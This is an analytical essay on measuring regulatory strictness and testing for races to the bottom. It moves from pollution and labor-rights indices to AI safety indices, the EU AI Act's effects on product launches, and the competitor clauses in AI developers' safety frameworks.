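Capital vintage is the age of plants and equipment. Regulators usually set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, which gives firms a reason to keep old plants running. Suppose a state has nine old plants that each spend 1% of their value added on pollution abatement and one new plant that must spend 8%. The average across the ten plants is 1.7%. If the state had required 12% instead, the company might never have built the new plant, and the average would have been 1%, making the state look laxer even though its standard was stricter.

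The evidence is mixed on whether abatement costs affect productivity less at older plants. A draft of *Plant Vintage, Technology, and Environmental Regulation*, which used data on 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990, suggested that they do, perhaps because regulators had exempted older plants from newer rules. In the version published in 2003, a plant's age no longer seemed to matter.

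Brunel and Levinson's earlier working paper, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, proposes measuring strictness by emissions, with a separate figure for each pollutant so that researchers don't have to weigh one against another. They would still have to adjust for the mix of industries and for how polluted a place was to begin with.

### Scoring laws and practices separately

Scoring only written rules leaves out enforcement and can bias a study's estimates, as Scrieciu (2015) warns in *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries*.

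The labor-rights index that Davies and Vadlamannati used scores laws and practices separately. Layna Mosley and Saika Uno built it from 37 indicators, each for one kind of violation, in six groups such as the right to strike and rights in export processing zones. Twenty-one concern the law, for example whether it lets an industry limit strikes, and the rest concern what governments and employers did. Mosley and Uno took their information from the US State Department's human-rights reports, the reports of two ILO committees, and annual surveys by an international confederation of trade unions. They weighted the indicators on the advice of two experts.

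Among the developing countries in Davies and Vadlamannati's draft, the correlation between the scores for labor laws and labor practices was only 0.20, which means the two scores shared 4% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Labor laws would therefore be a poor stand-in for labor practices in these countries. Random errors in either score would lower the correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

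Each indicator in the practices score records a violation only once a year, so the mark is the same whether a country arrests one union organizer or 500. The ILO reports also depend on complaints from unions, and a country that has crushed its unions may produce fewer complaints than one where they are free to object. The draft's documentation is also inconsistent, because it gives maximum scores of 28.5 for laws and 27.5 for practices, which add up to 56, but reports combined scores of up to 76.5 in rich countries.

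### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Any measure of practice also depends on who reports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of plants, paid them from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking).

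Under the old system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that exceeded the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most.

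Better reporting can also make conduct look worse, as may have happened in the human-rights reports used for the labor scores. If Gujarat had made the change everywhere at once, reported violations could have jumped while pollution fell.

### What the AI Safety Index scores

All four of Brunel and Levinson's obstacles apply to AI developers. A company may test its models thoroughly but protect them poorly from theft, so its rank depends on how a grader weights the two. Developers of the most dangerous models have the most reason to write detailed safeguards, so a detailed policy can reflect greater danger as well as greater care. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more reported incidents than a specialist tool, even if both companies are equally careful. New safeguards may also cover only new models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce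 large-scale risks from technology, noted in a 2025 grading sheet that Meta had not updated the documentation for one of its Llama 4 models to match its revised safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), issued in July, is the broadest current measure, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F. The table compares the scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

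| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

Anthropic's score is a C+, the highest grade in either edition.

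The index combines measures of what companies write with measures of what they do. The grade for safety frameworks comes mostly from what companies have published, while another domain includes tests of how their models behave. For whistleblowing, the institute has separate indicators for whether a company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers thought the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Mosley and Uno drew the same distinction between rules and practice, but the published governance grade combines all three indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

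A combined grade can hide a weakened commitment, which is the kind of change researchers look for when they study races to the bottom. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, although the company had in the meantime weakened its pledge to pause development. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The higher grade may still be fair, since reviewers judged the framework the most detailed of those they read. But a researcher who measured strictness only by the grades would have recorded an increase.

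The scoring also changed between editions. The institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added one on major safety incidents and one on military use. It also added Mistral and a new reviewer. Because reviewers grade whole domains, nobody can recalculate the July scores without the two new indicators.

Small changes in the scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C in the July table, though the text of the same report still gives it a C+. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a change of that size is larger than the usual disagreement between reviewers.

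Companies that don't answer the institute's survey lose marks because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and because unanswered questions leave reviewers with less evidence for other indicators. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five of the eight companies graded in December took part. Five of nine took part in July, but xAI was no longer among them.

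xAI's score then fell by 0.52. Its grade dropped from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, the subject of nearly half the survey's questions. Converting those letters to points, the two drops account for about 0.33 of the fall. Some of it may reflect worse conduct, since reviewers also found large gaps in xAI's safety tests, but the scores can't separate worse conduct from silence. All four companies that did not answer are at the bottom of the table. They may have lost marks by staying silent, or stayed silent because they had little to report.

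The graders also have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute states in a two-page summary that it wants to create reputational pressure for higher standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence for now. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was an early supporter of the institute, according to The American Bazaar, though xAI's failing grade does not suggest favoritism. None of this makes the grades wrong, but the reviewers know which company they are grading, and nobody can check how much their opinions of it affect the result.

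### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so businesses that use Mistral's models can adapt them and build in their own safety controls. Mistral said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also risky, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on those companies' power.

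The objection is partly right. On one indicator, developers earn credit for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A developer that gives its model away can hardly earn that credit, however careful it is. But businesses that can add safety controls may not do so, and a malicious user can remove the developer's controls. A grader has to decide whether to measure the developer's effort or the remaining risk, and open models will usually do better on effort.

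Openness also doesn't explain most of Mistral's score. The company had published no safety framework, had not answered the survey and did badly on safety tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai release open models too, and all three scored slightly higher. The institute could answer the objection by separately reporting the indicators that depend on controlling access to a model.

### Measures of disclosure, promises and compliance

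The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, so a company that discloses that it does little testing can outscore one that tests carefully and publishes nothing. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public documents themselves, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports and scored those that agreed, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added new companies, and the average fell to about 40.

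Those averages rise and then fall sharply, but only some of the change reflects transparency itself. Developers disclosed new information in 2024, while the method, the questions and the companies also changed. The researchers have a stake in the subject because they favor more disclosure, though yes-or-no questions leave them less room for discretion than letter grades do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the text of 12 companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), recording which of nine elements appear in each. All 12 policies describe safeguards for releasing models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

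These counts don't measure how strict each policy is. METR lists xAI's policy as having capability thresholds, although the passage it quotes describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". A company could also greatly weaken its promise to halt development, and METR would still count the promise. METR reads only published policies, so it doesn't mark companies down for ignoring a survey, and it leaves out companies without a policy. It has a different kind of stake, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and might like to see them succeed.

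SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks the same frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for its own grades, so agreement between the two ratings is not independent confirmation.

Ratings of compliance are the hardest to produce. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the scores relied on what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing how. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending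 on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it.

### Two developers with the same policy

Suppose developers A and B publish frameworks that promise the same ten safeguards. A keeps nine of the promises and reports the one it broke. B keeps five and reports none of the five it broke, but publishes more about its models in general. The mixed index below is a much simplified version of the Future of Life Institute's index. It averages each developer's text score (80 for both), its disclosure score, and the percentage of promises that outsiders believe it kept.

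| Measure | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Elements present in the framework, out of 9 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Disclosure, out of 100 | 55 | 70 | B |
| Mixed index, using publicly known breaches | 75 | 83 | B |
| Mixed index, using all breaches | 75 | 67 | A |
| Promises kept, out of 10 | 9 | 5 | A |

In the first mixed index, A scores 90 for its record because it admitted a breach, and B scores 100 because nobody knows about its five breaches. B leads because of its extra disclosure and because it hasn't reported those breaches. If all the breaches were known, B's record score would fall to 50 and A would move ahead.

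The example also shows how researchers could miss a race. Suppose B breaks two more promises next year because A has overtaken it in the market. B's framework stays the same, so measures of text and disclosure won't change, and the first mixed index will change only if someone reveals the breaches. Otherwise, a researcher using any of these measures would find no response to competition.

### What a usable series needs

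To detect a race to the bottom, a series of scores needs to cover the same items every year. Graders who add a question should apply it to earlier years as well, or publish the old score alongside the new one. They also need to score each item separately, so that others can recalculate the total with different weights.

Every version of a framework needs a date, because a study of whether developers match each other's changes has to establish who moved first. A twice-yearly index can't do that if one developer weakens its policy in February, another does so in April, and both changes appear in July. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows one way to keep such records: METR dated its August and November versions, and the later one includes a section for a list of changes.

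Written rules and actual practice need separate scores, as in the Mosley and Uno index. Outsiders can check some practices, such as whether a company published its test results before releasing a model. Others, such as security, require an inspector with access. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the developer should neither choose nor directly pay that inspector, and that someone else should repeat a sample of the checks. Where there is no evidence either way, graders should record the item as unknown, because a zero would count missing evidence as a violation.

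Finally, two people should code each item independently, without knowing which company wrote the text or when. Many frameworks use distinctive names for their safety levels, so someone would have to remove those first. The coders should then report how often they agreed, after allowing for chance. Suppose each coder marks 80% of the items as present, and they agree on 80% of them. Two coders marking items at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement is that low, a small change in a company's score could easily come from a different reading of the same words.

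## Whether strict AI rules move developers

To escape a strict pollution rule, a company usually has to move its factory to another jurisdiction. An AI developer's headquarters, researchers, computers and customers can all be in different countries, so whether a strict rule drives the developer away (link 2) depends on which of these the rule covers.

### What can move

A developer can change its legal home by filing papers. Researchers move less easily because they have families, visas and colleagues. A training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model, can move almost at once if another data center has enough free chips. A finished data center can't move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere, so rules should affect new sites first, as they did with factories. Product launches are the easiest to change, since a developer can withhold a product from one country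 without moving anyone or anything.

Suppose a country requires safety tests before anyone trains a large model there. A developer can avoid the tests by training the model abroad and still sell it in the country. If the country instead requires the tests before anyone sells the model there, training abroad doesn't avoid them. The developer has to comply, delay the launch, offer a different version or give up the market.

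The EU's AI Act mainly regulates selling. It covers companies that put AI models and systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A researcher who counted headquarters or data centers could therefore find no effect even if the Act kept products away from Europeans. It is better to measure whether and when products reach the EU.

A company gains by leaving a market only if complying costs more than the market is worth to it. If required tests cost $40 million a year, a developer that earns $300 million a year in Europe will stay, while one that would earn $10 million will leave. Developers with few European customers should therefore be the most likely to withhold products.

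Companies may also have some choice of regulator inside the EU. Under the AI Act, member states set up "sandboxes" in which a national authority supervises a company while it tests a system before launch. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that if these authorities interpret the Act differently, companies could pick the most favorable authority. This would be more like incorporating in Delaware than moving a factory, because the company could still sell throughout the EU. But the gain would be limited, since a sandbox can't relax the Act's rules or guarantee that a system complies with them.

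### Data protection as a precedent

The nearest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and in effect since May 25, 2018. It too is a rule on selling, because it covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU.

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a comparison of venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by about 31% for ventures that relied more on data. Deals for consumer-facing ventures had already fallen before GDPR took effect in May 2018, so treating the earlier period as unaffected would underestimate the law's effect on those ventures.

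Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated investors by location. Monthly EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals for American ventures. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, a statistically insignificant change. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which suggests that they wanted a partner who understood the new rules. Jia and colleagues suggest that promising startups may leave the EU to find money, but they measured changes in investment rather than relocation.

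If American investors switched from European startups to American ones, these estimates count the diverted deals twice, as Greenstone's county comparison did with relocated jobs. But the earlier study found similar effects when it compared the EU with countries other than the United States, so double counting probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

The effect on products looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused over a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. Because the law applied to developers everywhere, the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, so their estimates depend heavily on timing. If Google had purged abandoned apps in the same months, the data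 would look much the same.

Their survey of 650 German app developers gives some independent support. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates how many apps disappeared.

Studies of the AI Act also have few unaffected developers to use for comparison, because every large developer that sells in the EU has to follow it. A researcher can still compare what one developer offers in different markets.

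### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them more control over it. In this case the developer changed its product to keep the market.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, but they studied its effect on users, not on where AI developers locate. They compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for sharing code. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half for two business days and then recovered.

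This result is fragile. Kreitmeir and Raschky made eight estimates for those two days, covering four measures of activity and two groups of programmers, and only this one was statistically significant. Also, only 2.4% of these programmers publish a release on a typical day. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced programmers, and only small declines in routine tasks such as fixing bugs.

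*Beyond Code* (2025) uses a better design, comparing Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the block. A change caused by the block should reverse when access returns, whereas an unrelated trend would probably continue.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. A product that a developer has withheld from a country may still have users there, so researchers need to record official availability and actual use separately.

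### Early studies of the AI Act

Researchers have begun to study the AI Act's effects, mostly by looking at what happened after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, found that EU patent applications for core AI methods were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, compared with a 78.6% increase in the United States. They conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation. But the comparison stops at 2021, and the Act's first obligations did not apply until 2025. The EU was also increasing its spending on chips and AI research, so they attribute the result to regulation and industrial policy together.

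They also looked for a brain drain in the addresses on AI patents. In 2022, EU applicants filed the equivalent of 98 patents with inventors living in the United States, while American applicants filed the equivalent of 77 with inventors living in the EU. Even a large brain drain could leave both figures unchanged, because a researcher who leaves Paris to work for a Californian company becomes an American resident with an American employer and so appears in neither count.

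Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied AI medical devices over six years and found no sustained, significant change in approvals or patents after the Act was announced. Only one of their data sources showed a difference between EU and non-EU countries. This is evidence against an early panic, but the Act's most demanding duties for these devices, those on high-risk systems, had not yet taken effect.

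A strict rule can also attract investors by making a market more predictable. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) estimate that the EU's regulation of crypto-assets raised quarterly venture funding for European cryptocurrency startups by 7 to 9%, compared with startups in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The increase was 14 to 17% for late-stage investment, and early-stage investment did not change significantly. The comparison group is weak because Hong Kong introduced its own licensing regime in 2023, but the result is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that investors always avoid regulated markets.

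Total investment is a poor outcome measure for such studies because a few huge deals dominate it. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), mega-deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. In 2025, IT infrastructure took 65% of AI venture capital in Europe, but 28% in the EU alone. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of one deal for a response to a law. Counting deals, as the GDPR studies did, reduces this problem.

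Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for reactions to the AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. They searched more than four million project descriptions, one million discussions and 73 million notes on changes, up to a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Just over 1,500 of these records mentioned the Act. Some developers claimed that it did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. The study suggests that most people who share models there paid the Act little attention, but it can't count models that developers withdrew or never uploaded because of the Act.

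### Threats to leave and what followed

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and in September the company announced its first EU office, in Dublin.

Other companies said they would withhold products, and some did. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. When it released such models that September, the license excluded people and companies based in the EU. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its AI features in the EU. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

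In these cases, the companies kept their European customers and held back particular products, as we would expect from rules on selling. The cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which is an EU competition law for large platforms. The update that brought Apple's AI features to European iPhones also added French, German and other languages, so translation may have caused some of the delay.

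A company that opposes a law has a reason to blame it for a launch that was late anyway. The public cases are also a biased sample, because companies rarely announce that a product arrived on time. A fair test would need a list of all major launches, including those nobody complained about.

### Flight or exaggerated fear

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a May 2026 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that rules abroad are weakening American AI companies. ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 people working full-time for a year, and that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of the law. It adds that Chinese companies bear no comparable burden at home, which helps them catch up.

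These examples support link 1 more than link 2. The 355 engineers were about half a percent of Meta's roughly 70,000 employees, although the same work might be far more burdensome for a smaller company. ITIF's complaint also implies that American companies can't avoid EU rules by being based in the United States. If so, strict rules may slow developers down or delay their products, but moving would not help.

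Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues instead that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. He adds that any lead from looser rules would be brief, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But large, rich markets attract investment and also tend to regulate, so their size and wealth may explain the investment better than their rules do. The harbor-state comparison has the same weakness.

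The GDPR results are evidence that strict rules have economic costs, but the companies' behavior conflicts with predictions that large developers will leave. Rules on selling are more likely to delay launches and reduce the number of new products from small developers.

### Designs that could work now

The dates and thresholds in recent AI laws allow better tests than a comparison of Europe and the United States. The treated group in each test is the models or companies that a rule affects.

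| Source of variation | Treated group | Comparison group | Outcome | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines from August 2, 2026 | New general-purpose models in the EU | The same models in the UK and Switzerland | Days after first release anywhere | Other EU laws |
| Postponed EU high-risk duties | High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Other AI systems in the EU | Launches per month | Companies expected the postponement |
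| EU computing threshold | Models near the threshold | Models near levels with no legal meaning | Excess of models just below | Undisclosed or misreported computing |
| State revenue thresholds | Developers near $500 million | Developers near other revenue levels | Excess of developers just below | Too few developers |
| State laws with different start dates | Covered developers in California, New York and Illinois | Similar developers in other states | New offices and job advertisements | The laws may bind developers in other states |

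The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. If delays grew when the duties took effect, developers were responding to the written rule. If delays grew only once fines were possible, enforcement mattered more.

Suppose general-purpose models reached the EU an average of 10 days later than the UK before August 2026, and 40 days later from then on. Over the same period, the delay for the same companies' other AI products grew from 20 to 35 days because of other EU laws. The estimated effect of the fines would be 15 days, the 30-day increase for general-purpose models minus the 15-day increase for the other products. Models that never reach the EU have to be counted as delays of unknown length, because leaving them out would remove the strongest responses. The comparison would not detect a delay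 if a developer postponed its launch everywhere to comply.

Researchers need to decide what counts as a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announces a model, offers online access and publishes the weights, and when particular users deploy the model. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, opened online access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. Researchers studying the EU would have to record the date of online access for each market.

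The postponement of the high-risk duties allows a test in the other direction. They now start in December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If fear of the original deadline was holding back launches, launches of high-risk systems should have risen relative to launches of other AI systems once companies learned of the delay. Companies that expected the delay may have acted earlier, so researchers should also look for a rise before it became law. During the eight months between the two new dates, they will also be able to compare systems the duties already cover with those they do not yet cover.

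When a rule has a legal threshold, researchers can test for bunching, an unusual number of cases just below the limit. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model faces extra duties if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose the pattern at other sizes implies that 10 models should fall just below the limit and 9 just above, but a researcher finds 16 and 3. Six developers may have trained smaller models to avoid the duties, or evaded them by reporting less computing than they used.

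Bunching should be stronger among free, open-source models, because they lose a partial exemption from the ordinary duties when they cross the limit. Such a difference would be harder to explain by chance or a shared preference for round numbers. EU officials can also impose the extra duties on a model below the limit, which makes staying under it less attractive.

Revenue thresholds are less promising. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois' SB 315 uses the same figure. Few frontier developers are near that threshold. A developer with $450 million in revenue that grew 10% a month would pass the threshold within two months, and turning away customers to avoid the duties would probably cost more than complying.

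The state laws also start at different times, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Researchers could compare frontier developers' new offices and job advertisements in each state before and after its law took effect. But the 2025 version of New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a company that moved its laboratory to Texas and kept its New York customers would still have to comply. If researchers found no moves, they couldn't conclude that complying cost little, because moving the laboratory would not have exempted the company.

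Developers have little reason to move because of a state's AI law if they expect Congress to override it with a national law, which is called federal preemption. Abiri notes that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but Congress did not enact it. A researcher would need to record each serious attempt at preemption and check whether developers' plans changed when it became more or less likely to succeed.

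## Whether AI developers and governments match rivals' cuts

State and national governments seldom publish their reaction functions, meaning how they would respond to each other's policies, so researchers had to estimate them from data. Some AI developers have published part of theirs. A developer can also respond to a rival by weakening its own safeguards, without moving or leaving a market.

### Competitor clauses

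A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A competitor clause in a framework lets the developer lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks that 13 organizations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to risk relative to competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so indirectly. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more direct, and their wording changed over time.

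| Date | Developer | Position on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
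| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes the February line, but may still lower security if similar public models have weaker security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its clause with commitments that depend on what rivals do |

Three developers adopted such language within about six months, but the dates alone are poor evidence that they copied each other. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and that deadline explains why several documents appeared in the same month.

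The clauses also differ in how far they let standards fall. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival's safeguards are weaker and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 10 on some scale and a rival's were at 6, OpenAI could go down to 6.1. A rival with the same clause could not use that cut to justify its own, so the cuts would stop after one round. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such lower limit.

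On February 24, 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises some safeguards unconditionally, but three other commitments depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

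Two of the three commitments are promises to match rivals upward, but the second lapses as soon as one competitor fails to make the case. Suppose Anthropic has no lead, its unconditional safeguards are at 7, and four rivals are at 10. Anthropic has then promised to reach at least 10. If one rival drops to 3, Anthropic is allowed to drop to 7, although the rivals' average has fallen only to 8.25. A spatial lag built from that average would badly understate the drop in what Anthropic has promised, because the promise depends on the weakest rival.

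The definition of "highly capable" also affects when competitor commitments apply. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the term covers models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic explained in the same revision that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. A developer can therefore change when its commitments apply by revising the definition or the threshold, without editing the commitments themselves.

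### Willingness and use

A competitor clause shows that a developer wants the option of lowering its safeguards, but not that it has lowered them or even that the clause encourages cuts. Shops that promise to match any lower price can discourage rivals from cutting prices, since a rival would gain few customers by doing so. Competitor clauses might similarly discourage a developer from lowering its safeguards if it knew that others would quickly do the same and cancel any lead it gained.

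There is no public record of a developer invoking such a clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, and on May 28, 2026, it described the framework containing its clause as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is not evidence that Anthropic lowered its standards because of a rival, since developers also activate parts of a policy when their own models become more capable.

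A developer could also invoke a clause by mistake. Williams and colleagues point out that it would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not raise total risk. It may know little about safeguards the rival keeps confidential, so it could underestimate them and weaken its own, much as state officials weakened pollution rules after overestimating how many factories would leave. The third condition is doubtful even with full information, because if one chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second with equally weak safeguards exposes more people.

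### A laboratory race

In an experiment, researchers can see who moved first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who finished first or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

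In the planned tests, players chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later.

The evidence on link 4 comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 players. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. That model may overcorrect, because if two strangers start copying each other early in the game and continue, it treats their similarity as a fixed feature of the pair.

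The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction.

The known payoffs also allow a rough check of link 5. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 with a 10% maximum risk, and about 7 with a 90% maximum. Copying an opponent's Unsafe choices therefore didn't hurt players in the 10% group, but it greatly reduced their expected winnings in the 90% group. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often they would have chosen Unsafe without one, which is the comparison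 that defines a race to the bottom. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model could hurt many other people.

### When a rival causes delay

Competition can also slow developers down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose AI systems may be unsafe and who can each release now or wait. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, and its release reveals whether its system is safe. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and watch what happens to its rival. Because the two systems use similar methods, an accident at one firm suggests that the other's system may also be unsafe.

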